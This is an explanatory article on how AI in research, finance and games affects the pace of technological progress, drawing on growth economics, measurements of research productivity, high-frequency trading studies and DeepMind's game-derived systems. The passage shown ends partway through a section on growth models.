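# Which AI applications most shape the pace of technological progress

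## What the pace of technological progress is and how AI can change it

Technological progress is improvement in what people can make or do with given resources, such as more grain from a hectare, more computation from a chip, or more years of life from a treatment. Its pace is the rate at which a measured outcome of that kind improves, and this varies widely between fields. The density of transistors on chips grew by about 35% a year for fifty years, according to the magazine Asterisk, while US output per person has grown by about 2% a year over a century and a half.

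Only some applications of artificial intelligence (AI) change the pace of technological progress. A chatbot that halves the cost of answering a bank's customers improves an existing service. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can bring a new drug forward by years, and later biologists can build on its results. The question is whether AI that automates research, engineering and the decisions governing them has economic and strategic effects out of proportion to those of AI in fields such as games or finance. This differs from asking which application creates the most economic value, because an application can create a lot of value with little effect on the pace of progress, or the reverse.

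### Productivity, research and ideas

Economists usually track technology across a whole economy through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a bakery bakes 3% more bread with the same staff and ovens, its TFP has risen by 3%. TFP growth is the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contribution of extra workers and machines, so it includes the effects of new technology and of anything else that makes inputs more productive, such as better management or stiffer competition. This mix of causes underlies one of the main disputes in the field.

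Research and development (R&D) is the work of finding new products and methods and making them usable. In 1990 the economist Paul Romer gave the standard account of why it can sustain growth. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once. A second car factory needs its own workers and machines, but it can use the same blueprints as the first. Ideas are also only partly excludable, meaning that an inventor cannot keep the whole benefit. Economists call the part that goes to other people, firms or fields a spillover. Some of it goes to later inventors, who build on the idea without paying for it.

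An idea production function puts this into an equation. In its simple form:

$$\dot{A} = \delta \, S^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

A is the stock of existing ideas, representing the level of technology, and A with a dot over it is the number of new ideas that researchers add in a year. S is research effort, measured in researchers or spending. The factor δ covers everything else that affects research productivity, such as instruments and institutions. The exponents λ and φ are elasticities, which give the percentage change in an outcome when one input rises by 1%. If λ is 0.5, 1% more research effort produces about 0.5% more new ideas. The gain can be smaller than the increase in effort because two laboratories may be pursuing the same result. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the number of new ones. It is positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones, and negative if new ideas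 get harder to find because the easy ones are gone.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, set out the two classic choices for φ. Romer put both exponents at one, which makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of researchers: double the researchers, and technology grows twice as fast for good. But the US has multiplied its researchers, and its growth rate has stayed about where it was. Charles Jones therefore proposed in 1995 that φ is below one. To see what follows, divide both sides of the equation by A:

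$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta \, \frac{S^{\lambda}}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

When φ is below one, the denominator grows as technology advances, so the growth rate falls unless research effort keeps rising. Research then has diminishing returns, meaning that each further advance takes more effort than the last.

### Level effects and growth effects

An innovation has a level effect if it raises output once without changing later growth. It has a growth effect if it changes the rate of improvement, whether temporarily or permanently. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, for example, one AI application might raise output by 1% immediately and leave growth at 2%, which is a level effect. Another might leave today's output unchanged but raise growth to 2.1% a year, which is a growth effect.

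| | Output after 10 years | Output after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither application | 121.9 | 269.2 |
| One-off gain of 1% | 123.1 | 271.9 |
| 0.1 points of extra growth a year | 123.1 | 282.7 |

After ten years, the growth effect and the level effect each add 1% to output. After fifty, the growth effect adds 5% and the level effect still adds 1%. The table slightly overstates the advantage of the growth effect, because the level effect delivers its full gain immediately. Without discounting, the cumulative extra output from faster growth only catches up at around year 20. A government or firm with a short horizon might reasonably choose the one-off 1% gain.

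A growth effect that stops becomes a level effect. If the extra 0.1 points lasted ten years and then vanished, the economy would stay about 1% richer, just as with the one-off gain. Diminishing returns make this the normal case for research. If AI doubles the effective research effort in a field once, and effort then grows at its usual rate, Romer's version has the field advancing twice as fast as it otherwise would have, forever. In Jones's version, the field speeds up at first, then drifts back to its old rate as its problems get harder sooner, but it stays permanently ahead of its old path. If effort was already doubling every ten years, that lead is about ten years. To sustain the faster pace, AI would have to keep research effort growing faster than before.

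Much of the disagreement among economists about AI and growth stems from where they include AI in their models. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) contrasts two of the best-known positions. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55% over ten years. He considered AI taking over tasks in ordinary production but left out changes to the process of science because he thought large ones were unlikely within that time. In the same year, Jones considered growth of perhaps 10% a year if AI could replace human innovators, as a thought experiment rather than a forecast. Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to remain necessary in science, and they would call even a rise in growth from 2% to 4% transformational.

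Automating production can raise the growth rate of output as well as its level. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines do all the work of production, including building more machines. In these models, growth accelerates dramatically even if no research is automated. The effect of automating research alone is less certain. The rule that automating production raises the level of output while automating research raises its growth rate fits partial automation, where human labour is still the scarce input.

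### The evidence on diminishing returns

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known measurement of research productivity, which it defines as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. This ratio stays constant in Romer's model, but the paper found it falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. The paper's clearest case is Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density on chips roughly every two years. Sustaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to Asterisk, the economists estimated the number of researchers from the R&D spending of dozens of semiconductor firms between 1971 and 2014. The growth in effort implies that research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year. Research productivity also fell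 in crops, medicine and the US economy as a whole, though at different rates.

The industry kept chips improving at a constant pace by steadily increasing its research effort. In Jones's version, an economy can do that only while its supply of researchers grows, which ultimately requires a growing population. Research done by machines would lift that limit. Diminishing returns therefore reduce what each automated researcher contributes, but they also make a new source of researchers more valuable.

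Later work disputes the interpretation more than the numbers. Bloom and colleagues inferred the flow of ideas from growth itself, so if crop yields rose slowly relative to research effort, they concluded that research was becoming less productive. But yields could also rise slowly if researchers bred excellent seed and farmers did not buy it. Fort and colleagues therefore measured the links from R&D to ideas and from ideas to growth separately, using patents to stand for ideas. They matched the patents to Census records of every US private-sector business with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per real dollar of R&D rose, and the elasticity of a firm's patents to its own R&D spending almost doubled, from 0.26 in 1977 to 0.48 in 2016. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that link did not weaken. The growth not explained by patents declined,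 particularly after 2002. This suggests that something other than firms' own research is holding growth down, and Asterisk proposes that productive firms no longer take customers from unproductive ones.

This is good evidence that R&D still yields inventions, but weaker evidence against diminishing returns as the equation defines them. Patents per dollar correspond to the *number* of new ideas per unit of effort, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured the growth *rate* per researcher. If φ were 0.5 and λ were one, the number of new ideas per researcher would rise as knowledge accumulated while the growth rate per researcher fell, so both sets of findings could be true. The elasticities are also not causal estimates, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting scarcer.

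Another objection concerns how research effort spreads across products. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a family of models in which a constant number of researchers can improve any one product at a steady rate, but a growing population of researchers splits among ever more products. Data on single goods such as chips seem to refute these models, since research effort per good rose. Aghion and co-authors replied in 2025 that entrepreneurs may work on a product until it gets too hard to improve, then replace it with a new one that has room to improve. Trammell's best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per unit of research effort, and the evidence seems to roughly support this.

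The dispute bears on how much large numbers of automated researchers would achieve, a point central to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), where Goldschlag works. If falling gains per researcher are the main constraint, the remedy is more researchers, human or artificial. If the constraint lies in markets or regulation, AI could double the number of patents while TFP might rise much less.

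### Three routes from an application to the pace

AI can change the pace of technological progress most directly by doing research or engineering tasks, such as proposing a molecule, writing simulation code or analysing a test. This adds to research effort S, or lets each scientist get more done. Agrawal and colleagues divide scientific work into generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing, and their model multiplies the productivities of these stages to get the productivity of science. They see the greatest potential so far in design. Their standard example is AlphaFold, the protein-structure program whose creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A slow stage can still become a bottleneck that limits the whole process, however fast the other stages run.

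AI can also improve decisions about which research questions to pursue, which grants to fund and which clinical trials to allow. Better decisions let the same effort achieve more, so they raise δ in the equation. If a funder picks projects well enough to get 5% more discoveries from the same budget, that equals a 5% gain in output from every researcher it supports. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, suggested in 2019 that red tape and perhaps changes in culture have made researchers dramatically less productive. If he is even partly right, better decisions could recover a lot of lost productivity. But these decisions require what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment, which includes weighing conflicting objectives, some of them ethical. They assume this will be hard for AI for the next ten years or so.

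Finally, an application that neither does nor directs research can still supply money, tools or methods that research uses. A profitable product can pay for a laboratory. Software written for another purpose can turn out to be good scientific equipment, and a learning method developed on one problem may work on another. These tools and methods are often spillovers, so they are easy to overlook and hard to attribute to a source. Revenue changes S only if it adds to total research funding rather than replacing another source.

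### Why the biggest earner may not change the pace most

An application's revenue depends on what users will pay for their own benefit, but its effect on the pace of progress depends heavily on benefits to people who pay nothing. There is some evidence that revenue and these wider benefits have been diverging. According to Asterisk's account of Fort and colleagues' results, US firms now produce about three times as many breakthrough patents per R&D dollar as in 1977. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, which suggests that others built on it. Over the same period, the stock-market value of the average patent fell. The two figures cover different sets of patents, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with inventors contributing more to progress while earning less from it.

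A product can also earn well while barely advancing technology. In the product-variety models that Trammell describes, each innovator needs a monopoly on something to recover its costs, so firms spend heavily on R&D for slightly different versions of the same thing. These versions earn real revenue, but the underlying technology hardly improves. Trammell doubts that such waste has been extreme enough to explain the growth record, but it doesn't need to be that extreme to explain individual products.

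An application's earnings also depend on the size of its market. An AI system that trims the cost of office work across a whole economy has many paying customers, but its effect may be almost entirely on the level of output rather than its growth rate. A research tool with a few thousand users cannot earn as much, but if it added 0.1 points to annual growth and kept doing so, its contribution to output would overtake a one-off gain of 1% shortly after the tenth year. A high earner can still change the pace of progress a great deal if enough of its money goes to research that would otherwise not have been funded.

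## What AI in finance and games contributes

AI in finance and games can contribute to technological progress. Bank lending affects which firms can grow, and some of the methods behind AI's results in mathematics came from programs that played board games. Both fields are also common examples of where AI can earn a lot of money without advancing technology, and this is true of some uses, such as winning a trade by a few millionths of a second or drawing scenery for a video game.

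### Estimating the direct effect

Economists often estimate the effect of making an activity cheaper with Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. In its simplest form, the gain in output is roughly the cost saving multiplied by the activity's share of the economy:

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} \approx s \times c$$

When AI lowers the cost of an activity, the gain in output is the activity's share of gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by the proportion by which its cost falls. Suppose that processing loan applications and insurance claims takes up 2% of GDP, and AI makes this work 25% cheaper. The gain is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5% of GDP. Of every $100 the economy spends, this work now takes $1.50 instead of $2, so the workers and machines behind the other 50 cents can make something else. This raises GDP once and does not lastingly raise its growth rate.

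In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) applied this method to AI as a whole. He multiplied the fraction of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each, taking both inputs from existing studies. His April 2024 draft estimated a TFP gain of 0.71% over ten years. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) gives a later figure of under 0.66%. Acemoglu also thought AI would do less well at tasks where success depends on context and is hard to measure. Allowing for these tasks lowered the draft's estimate to under 0.55%, the figure Agrawal and colleagues cite.

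Estimates depend heavily on their inputs. Fruits and Stout report that Alex Arnon and Kent Smetters, of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, expect AI to affect about 10% of US GDP in the short run and 15% over two decades. Arnon and Smetters assume that current tools save 25% of labour costs, perhaps rising to 40%. Multiplying these numbers gives savings of 2.5% of GDP in the short run and 6% after twenty years. Both are upper limits, since labour is only part of the cost of most tasks, but even half of 6% would be several times Acemoglu's estimate. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on Acemoglu's draft, suggested that 0.71 percentage points of extra growth a year was plausible, about ten times his estimate.

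The formula works best for small changes. If AI made the paperwork in the example free and people wanted no more of it than before, the gain would be about 2%, with nothing left to save. The formula also assumes that what people pay for an activity reflects its value to the economy, which is doubtful for parts of finance.

A more serious criticism is that this method leaves out new technology. If research laboratories accounted for 2% of GDP and AI made their work 25% cheaper, the formula would give the same 0.5% as for insurance claims. But laboratories with fixed budgets could then do a third more research, and the formula has no term for what they would discover. Acemoglu deliberately excludes such discoveries from his estimate. The omission matters less for most of finance and games, so the theorem is a reasonable place to start.

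### Races for speed in financial markets

When the price of a contract on the main US stock index jumps in Chicago, offers to sell related assets elsewhere briefly stay at the old price. Fast traders rush to buy at that price, while the firms that posted the offers rush to cancel them. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Both sides are acting on the same public information, so whoever wins the race adds almost no new information to the market.

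Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured how often this happens. Ordinary exchange records leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. The UK's financial regulator therefore obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data covered the 350 largest UK stocks over 43 trading days in 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages, timed to a millionth of a second. The economists counted a race when at least two traders tried to act on the same stock at the same price at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed.

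The 100 largest stocks had about one race per stock per minute, and these races made up 22% of trading volume. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, for an average prize of about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races. They also did about 80% of the trading against stale offers, while other firms had posted 58% of the stale offers taken in races. Much of the racing therefore moves money from the rest of the market to a few fast firms.

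Race profits came to about £60 million a year in the UK. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated this to around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). That is less than 0.01% of world output, though it excludes currencies, bonds and other assets. In the London data, race profits were about £42 for every £1 million traded. The economists calculated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

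An AI system that helps a firm react faster lets it win races that another firm would have won. The system's vendor might charge a great deal for it, yet investors would be no better off. Hulten's formula would also give a misleading result here, because if AI cut the cost of racing by 25%, firms would probably spend the saving on getting faster still, and no workers or machines would move to other uses. The prize only goes to a different firm, but the race uses up real resources, including microwave links, undersea cables, custom hardware and highly skilled people, some of whom could be doing research instead.

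A change in exchange rules would do more good than better AI. If an exchange collected orders over a short interval and matched them together, traders would gain nothing by arriving a microsecond earlier. The London numbers cover all automated trading, most of which is presumably simple and very fast, so they do not measure what AI adds. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the move from trading floors to electronic markets has, on the whole, made trading cheaper.

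### Pricing and lending

AI can also help a trader learn something the market does not yet know, for example by checking thousands of company reports for early signs of falling sales. Trading on this information moves share prices closer to what firms are worth, which helps investors put money into productive ones. Still, the trader's profit can far exceed the public benefit. A fund that spots bad news a day early can profit greatly, but correcting a share price one day sooner rarely affects whether a company builds a factory.

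Lending affects what firms can do more directly, and there is some evidence on AI's role in it. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (Piao, Wang and Weng, 2025), a working paper, matches a Census Bureau technology survey to banks' small-business loans. The share of banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019. Banks that used more AI lent significantly more to distant borrowers, about whom they have little of the informal knowledge a local branch picks up. These banks also charged lower interest rates and had fewer defaults, according to *How AI provides an edge in lending* (Williams, 2025).

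Banks that adopt AI early may simply be better run. Piao and colleagues tried to account for this by using each bank's distance from AI vendors, which should affect how much AI it uses without otherwise affecting its loans. Even if AI caused the improvement, it's unclear how much the economy gained. The banks may have found good borrowers whom nobody else would have funded, or they may have taken good borrowers from rivals and left the rivals with riskier ones. Data on the borrowers' later productivity would help settle this. The survey years also predate today's language models, which can read accounts and business plans that older credit models could not.

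Lending algorithms still make systematic mistakes. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lender and found that the lender's model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected both errors, but lenders leave them out to comply with fair-lending laws. More accurate pricing of personal loans would make credit fairer in one sense, but it would probably do little to speed up technological progress, because few people take out personal loans to fund inventions.

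If AI steers business loans to more productive firms, TFP rises because capital is better used. The gain stops growing once lenders have corrected their worst mistakes, so this is mostly a level effect. It might be a large one if Asterisk is right that productive firms have stopped taking customers from unproductive ones, and if a shortage of credit is part of the reason. The effect on research is probably weaker, since young firms with nothing to sell tend to rely on venture capital and grants rather than bank loans.

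Finance can also pay for AI research. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that traded using machine learning and funded DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek released models that other developers could build on. In the idea production function, High-Flyer's trading profits increased research effort, whatever effect the trades themselves had on the economy. This is only one case, though, and most trading firms don't start AI laboratories.

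### From board games to algorithms and proofs

The direct effect of AI in games is small. If games made up 0.2% of an economy and AI made them 25% cheaper to produce, output would rise by 0.05%. AI might also make games better, which GDP statistics can miss, but better games seldom help anyone invent anything.

The indirect effect comes from AI research that used games as a test. Go is a board game with about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, far too many for a computer to check. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes how it worked. A neural network first learned from human games which moves were plausible, then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. During a match, the program searched only the lines of play that looked promising. A later version, AlphaZero,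 started with only the rules and within hours could beat the best chess programs of the time.

DeepMind's researchers later applied AlphaZero to other problems by rewriting them as games. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) did this for matrix multiplication in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. Matrices are tables of numbers, and neural networks do most of their arithmetic on them. The usual method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. In the researchers' game, each move adds one multiplication to the method, and the aim is to reach a correct method in as few moves as possible. Their program, AlphaTensor, found a method that takes 47. This method works only in a special arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1, but AlphaTensor also improved on known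 methods for some other matrix sizes in ordinary arithmetic.

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) built a similar game in which each move adds one processor instruction to a sorting program. Their system, AlphaDev, sorted three items in 17 instructions instead of 18, and five items in 42 instead of 46. Programmers added its routines to a standard software library with several million users. In separate tests on short lists of varying length, AlphaDev's programs ran about 4% to 6% faster than human-written ones. These gains are useful because computers run sorting code trillions of times a day, but each is a one-time improvement to a small part of computing.

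The method also transferred to mathematics. AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Together with a geometry program, it scored 28 out of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof's developers acknowledged that it has limits on other kinds of hard problems, according to Nature Asia (2025).

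The connection is looser for AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025. Hassabis compares its search for better programs to AlphaGo's search for better moves, but *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a different mechanism, modelled on natural selection. A language model modifies a population of programs, an automatic test scores the results, and the better programs become the basis for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. AlphaTensor, which was built specifically for matrix multiplication, had not managed this. Matej Balog, who had worked on AlphaTensor, told VentureBeat in *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that it was surprising for a more general system to do better.

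Hassabis also presents AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, as a result of AlphaGo's success. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from protein structures that biologists had already worked out, and it did not play games against itself. The work on Go probably gave the project an experienced team and the confidence to attempt a hard scientific problem, more than a particular algorithm.

### Graphics processors

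Gaming also helped to pay for the hardware that runs most AI. A 3D game has to work out the colours of millions of pixels many times a second, using much the same calculations for each. Graphics processors therefore have many simple units working in parallel, whereas an ordinary processor has a few fast ones. Neural networks also repeat simple arithmetic on large tables of numbers, so graphics processors suit them well.

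Designing a new chip costs a great deal before the first sale. From the 1990s, each generation of games gave millions of players a reason to buy faster graphics cards, and those sales paid for the next design. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released software that made it much easier to use its graphics processors for general calculation. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained an image-recognition network on two of Nvidia's gaming cards. Its victory in a major competition persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks.

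### How much credit games deserve

The contribution of games can fairly be measured by how much later these advances would have come without them. Matrix multiplication allows a rough estimate. AlphaEvolve beat AlphaTensor's approach less than three years after AlphaTensor appeared, without using AlphaZero. If AlphaEvolve would have arrived on the same date even without game-playing methods, those methods brought faster multiplication forward by at most a few years. That assumption is shaky, because the same company built both systems and Balog worked on both.

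Games attracted AI researchers because they have exact rules and clear scores, let programs practise easily, and have human champions to compare against. Computer code and formal proofs can also be checked automatically, so researchers might have developed similar methods there, but they would have had less to work with in 2016. Lean's main library of formal mathematics, for example, dates from 2017. Researchers were also using games to study machine learning long before AlphaGo. Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that learned from experience in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned by playing itself in the early 1990s. Without games, researchers would have lost decades of useful experiments.

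Games may have contributed most through general-purpose AI. Hassabis writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's main AI model, use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. If those techniques account for much of Gemini's ability to reason, games have contributed far more than a few faster algorithms. But Hassabis leads the company that built all these systems, and he doesn't estimate how much of Gemini's performance comes from those techniques. Language models also depend on vast amounts of text and on network designs that came from work on translation.

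The case for a long delay seems stronger for graphics processors. Engineers, film studios and scientists also wanted parallel chips, but they were a much smaller market than game players. Neural-network research would have continued without gaming cards. In 2012 Google researchers trained a large network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, though few universities could have afforded that. Companies could also have designed chips specifically for AI, as Google later did, but they had less reason to spend the money before neural networks had proved useful.

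AI made for the games industry today will not necessarily have similar effects. DeepMind built AlphaGo to advance AI, and game players did not pay for it. Players paid for graphics processors to get better pictures, and most of the benefit to AI was unplanned. Nvidia has earned more from data centres than from games since 2022, so even a very successful new game now adds little to the money available for designing AI chips.

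## Whether automating research is worth more than automating other work

AI in finance and games has mostly helped research indirectly, by supplying money, hardware and methods. Several leaders of AI companies expect AI's greatest benefits to come from doing research directly. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett describe and dispute this view in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. They report that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Hassabis has talked about AI curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks AI may spread throughout the economy as the transistor did, but he expects its effect on science to "surpass everything else".

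The argument that automating research is worth more than automating other work has four premises: research drives long-run growth, society gains far more from research than the people who pay for it do, AI can do research, and it can do so before it takes over most other work.

Erdil and Barnett think the conclusion is very likely wrong. They agree that a technology that fully automated R&D, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they expect that any AI able to do this could also do most other jobs, and that it would create more value in those jobs.

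### How much growth comes from research

In Charles Jones's theory, research drives long-run growth, though population ultimately limits it. But in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), he attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth. He attributes more than 80% to better education, people and resources moving to more productive uses, and a rising share of workers doing research. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), he calls such forces inherently temporary, since a country cannot keep raising the share of its people in universities and laboratories. Research contributed more than the 20% attributed to population growth, because the growth from a rising share of workers in research also counts as its contribution.

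Erdil and Barnett estimate how much formal R&D contributes to productivity growth. Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9% a year. About half of this came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more equipment, buildings and software. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) contributed about 0.8 percentage points. They estimate that private R&D supplied 0.2 points of this and public R&D another 0.2, so research accounts for half of TFP growth but only about 20% of labour productivity growth. They attribute the rest of TFP growth to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

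The figure for private R&D leaves out part of what private research contributes. It comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector Total Factor Productivity*, which counts only spillovers to other firms. The bureau's *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) explains that official statistics already count a laboratory's staff and equipment as inputs, and that their cost roughly equals what the research earns for its owner. Only the extra benefit to other firms therefore appears in total factor productivity.

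The note also cites another government agency's estimate of the direct benefit of research, about 0.2 points of GDP growth a year between 1987 and 2007. Adding this brings the total contribution of research to about 0.6 points, or roughly 30% of labour productivity growth. The sum is rough because the periods don't quite match, the bureau says the direct figure is not an exact productivity contribution, and its own spillover figure relies on an assumed return of 30%.

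Growth accounting also attributes to capital some growth that research made possible. When a factory buys a better machine, the accounts record more capital, even if the machine couldn't have been built without earlier research. Higher productivity makes further investment worthwhile too. In the standard growth model, if capital earns a third of income, each point of TFP growth eventually leads to about half a point of growth from extra capital. If research's 0.6 points had the same effect, its contribution would rise to 0.9 points, nearly half of labour productivity growth.

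*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) goes further and attributes all TFP growth to ideas produced by research. Bloom and colleagues make a similar assumption, which Erdil and Barnett call unsupported. They have a point. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US TFP grew by 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2019. From 2019 to 2025, output grew by 2.7% a year and combined inputs by 1.6%, which leaves about 1.1% for TFP. Knowledge from research builds up slowly, so something else probably caused much of the increase. Erdil and Barnett's 20% is a fair estimate of what R&D adds through TFP alone, but it probably understates how much growth would disappear without research.

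### What a dollar of research returns

Research can be a minor source of growth and still be a bargain, because it costs so little compared with the rest of the economy. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate its return with a thought experiment (this is Benjamin Jones, not Charles). Suppose a country stopped all innovation for a year, then resumed exactly the same projects. It would save a year's research spending, but every later advance would arrive a year late, leaving people poorer by one year's growth in every future year. The benefit of each dollar of research is then:

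$$\rho = \frac{g/r}{x/y}$$

Here g is the annual growth of income per person, x/y is research spending as a share of GDP, and r is the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit is worth for each year it is delayed. Dividing g by r gives today's value of a permanent gain in income. For the US, Jones and Summers use growth of 1.8%, research spending of 2.7% of GDP and a discount rate of 5%. The gain is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36% of a year's GDP, and dividing this by 2.7% gives $13.30 for each dollar spent. Because the method compares all research spending with all growth, it includes failed projects and benefits to imitators and customers.

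Jones and Summers then change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar of R&D |
|---|---|
| Research causes all growth, with no delay | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years on average | $9.60 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Net private investment in capital also counts as a cost | $5.30 |
| All capital deepening also counts as a cost | $4.00 |
| Official figures overstate inflation by 0.65 points a year | $18.10 |
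| The value of longer lives counts, on cautious assumptions | $15.80 |

They consider about $5 a conservative average, and think reasonable allowances for inflation or health could raise it to $10 or even $20. Studies they review suggest that firms earn 20% to 30% a year on their own R&D, much less than the 67% annual return to society that corresponds to the baseline of $13.30.

These estimates are averages over all existing research, but AI would add new research, so Jones and Summers also estimate the return on an extra dollar, which ranges from $3.70 to $11.40. The return is lowest if additional researchers mostly duplicate one another's work. This is a concern for AI because many copies of one model may tend to produce the same ideas.

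The baseline also assumes that research causes all growth, which Erdil and Barnett deny. But the return is still high using their numbers. If research adds only 0.4 percentage points to growth each year, the formula gives about $3 per dollar, or a little over $2 with a delay of 6.5 years. By comparison, a firm normally hires ordinary workers until the last dollar of wages brings in about a dollar of output.

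Government budgets provide more direct evidence, because Congress often changes research funding for reasons unrelated to the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) classified all the significant postwar changes in research funding at five federal agencies and tracked productivity afterwards. Increases in non-defence research raised business productivity in the long run, with implied returns of 140% to 210% in the latest version of the paper. The first version, *The Returns to Government R&D*, attributed about a quarter of business TFP growth since the Second World War to government research, the figure Erdil and Barnett used. The December 2025 version lowers it to a fifth. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens find that their estimates broadly agree with other evidence on private and total R&D. They estimate that fully funding the research increases authorised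 in the CHIPS and Science Act would raise US productivity by 0.2% to 0.4%, but only after seven years or more.

The second premise is therefore well supported, but it also supports one of Erdil and Barnett's better arguments. Suppose an AI system could produce $5 of benefits in a laboratory that keeps only $1 of them, or $2 in an accounting department that keeps it all. The accounting department would outbid the laboratory for the system. Spillovers make research more valuable to society, but they also make companies less likely to use AI for it. This is a good reason to expect most of AI's revenue to come from ordinary work, but it doesn't show that ordinary work is the best use of AI.

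Comparisons based on GDP also leave out much of what Amodei and Hassabis hope for. If AI cured a common cancer, most of the benefit would be extra years of life, which GDP barely counts. Jones and Summers cite William Nordhaus's estimate that the annual gains from rising life expectancy were larger than the measured growth in consumption. Erdil and Barnett reply that broad automation will be the main way AI speeds up medicine too, for example by building the infrastructure that experiments need. They may be right, but their growth figures are poor evidence for it because those figures barely reflect medical progress.

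### More workers or more researchers

Erdil and Barnett's main argument for broad automation is that output responds more to labour than to research. The elasticity of US output with respect to labour is about 0.6, while they put the elasticity with respect to research at around 0.12. Even if all TFP growth came from research, Bloom and colleagues' results would imply an elasticity of only about 0.3. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour. They argue that AI would create the most value by taking over the work that the economy spends the most on.

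They find some confirmation in how the US invests. Capital deepening accounts for about 50% of labour productivity growth and private R&D for about 10%, and the country spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private R&D. Both ratios are five to one. However, the 10% consists of spillovers, which firms have no reason to pay for. The ratios still match if the direct benefit to firms is about as large as the spillovers, as the older estimates suggest. But that match would show only what is profitable for firms, and research could still be worth much more to everyone else.

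The elasticities compare automating all labour with automating all research, but the answer changes if the number of AI workers is limited. On Erdil and Barnett's figures, 1% more research labour costs a twentieth as much as 1% more labour in general but eventually raises output by a fifth as much. A dollar spent on research labour therefore adds about four times as much output as a dollar spent on labour in general. The true advantage is probably smaller, because part of the research elasticity comes from laboratories and equipment, and because the gains arrive later. It would also shrink as the number of AI researchers grew. If AI workers were scarce, the first hundred thousand might still do the most good in research, even if hundreds of millions would do more good spread across the economy.

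### What growth models predict

An economy full of AI workers would differ from today's in ways that elasticities cannot capture. The models that Trammell and Korinek review account for such differences, and on the whole their results support broad automation.

In the simplest model of automated production, if each machine can build another in a year, the number of machines doubles every year without any new inventions. If technology also keeps improving, each machine soon builds two a year, then three, and growth accelerates.

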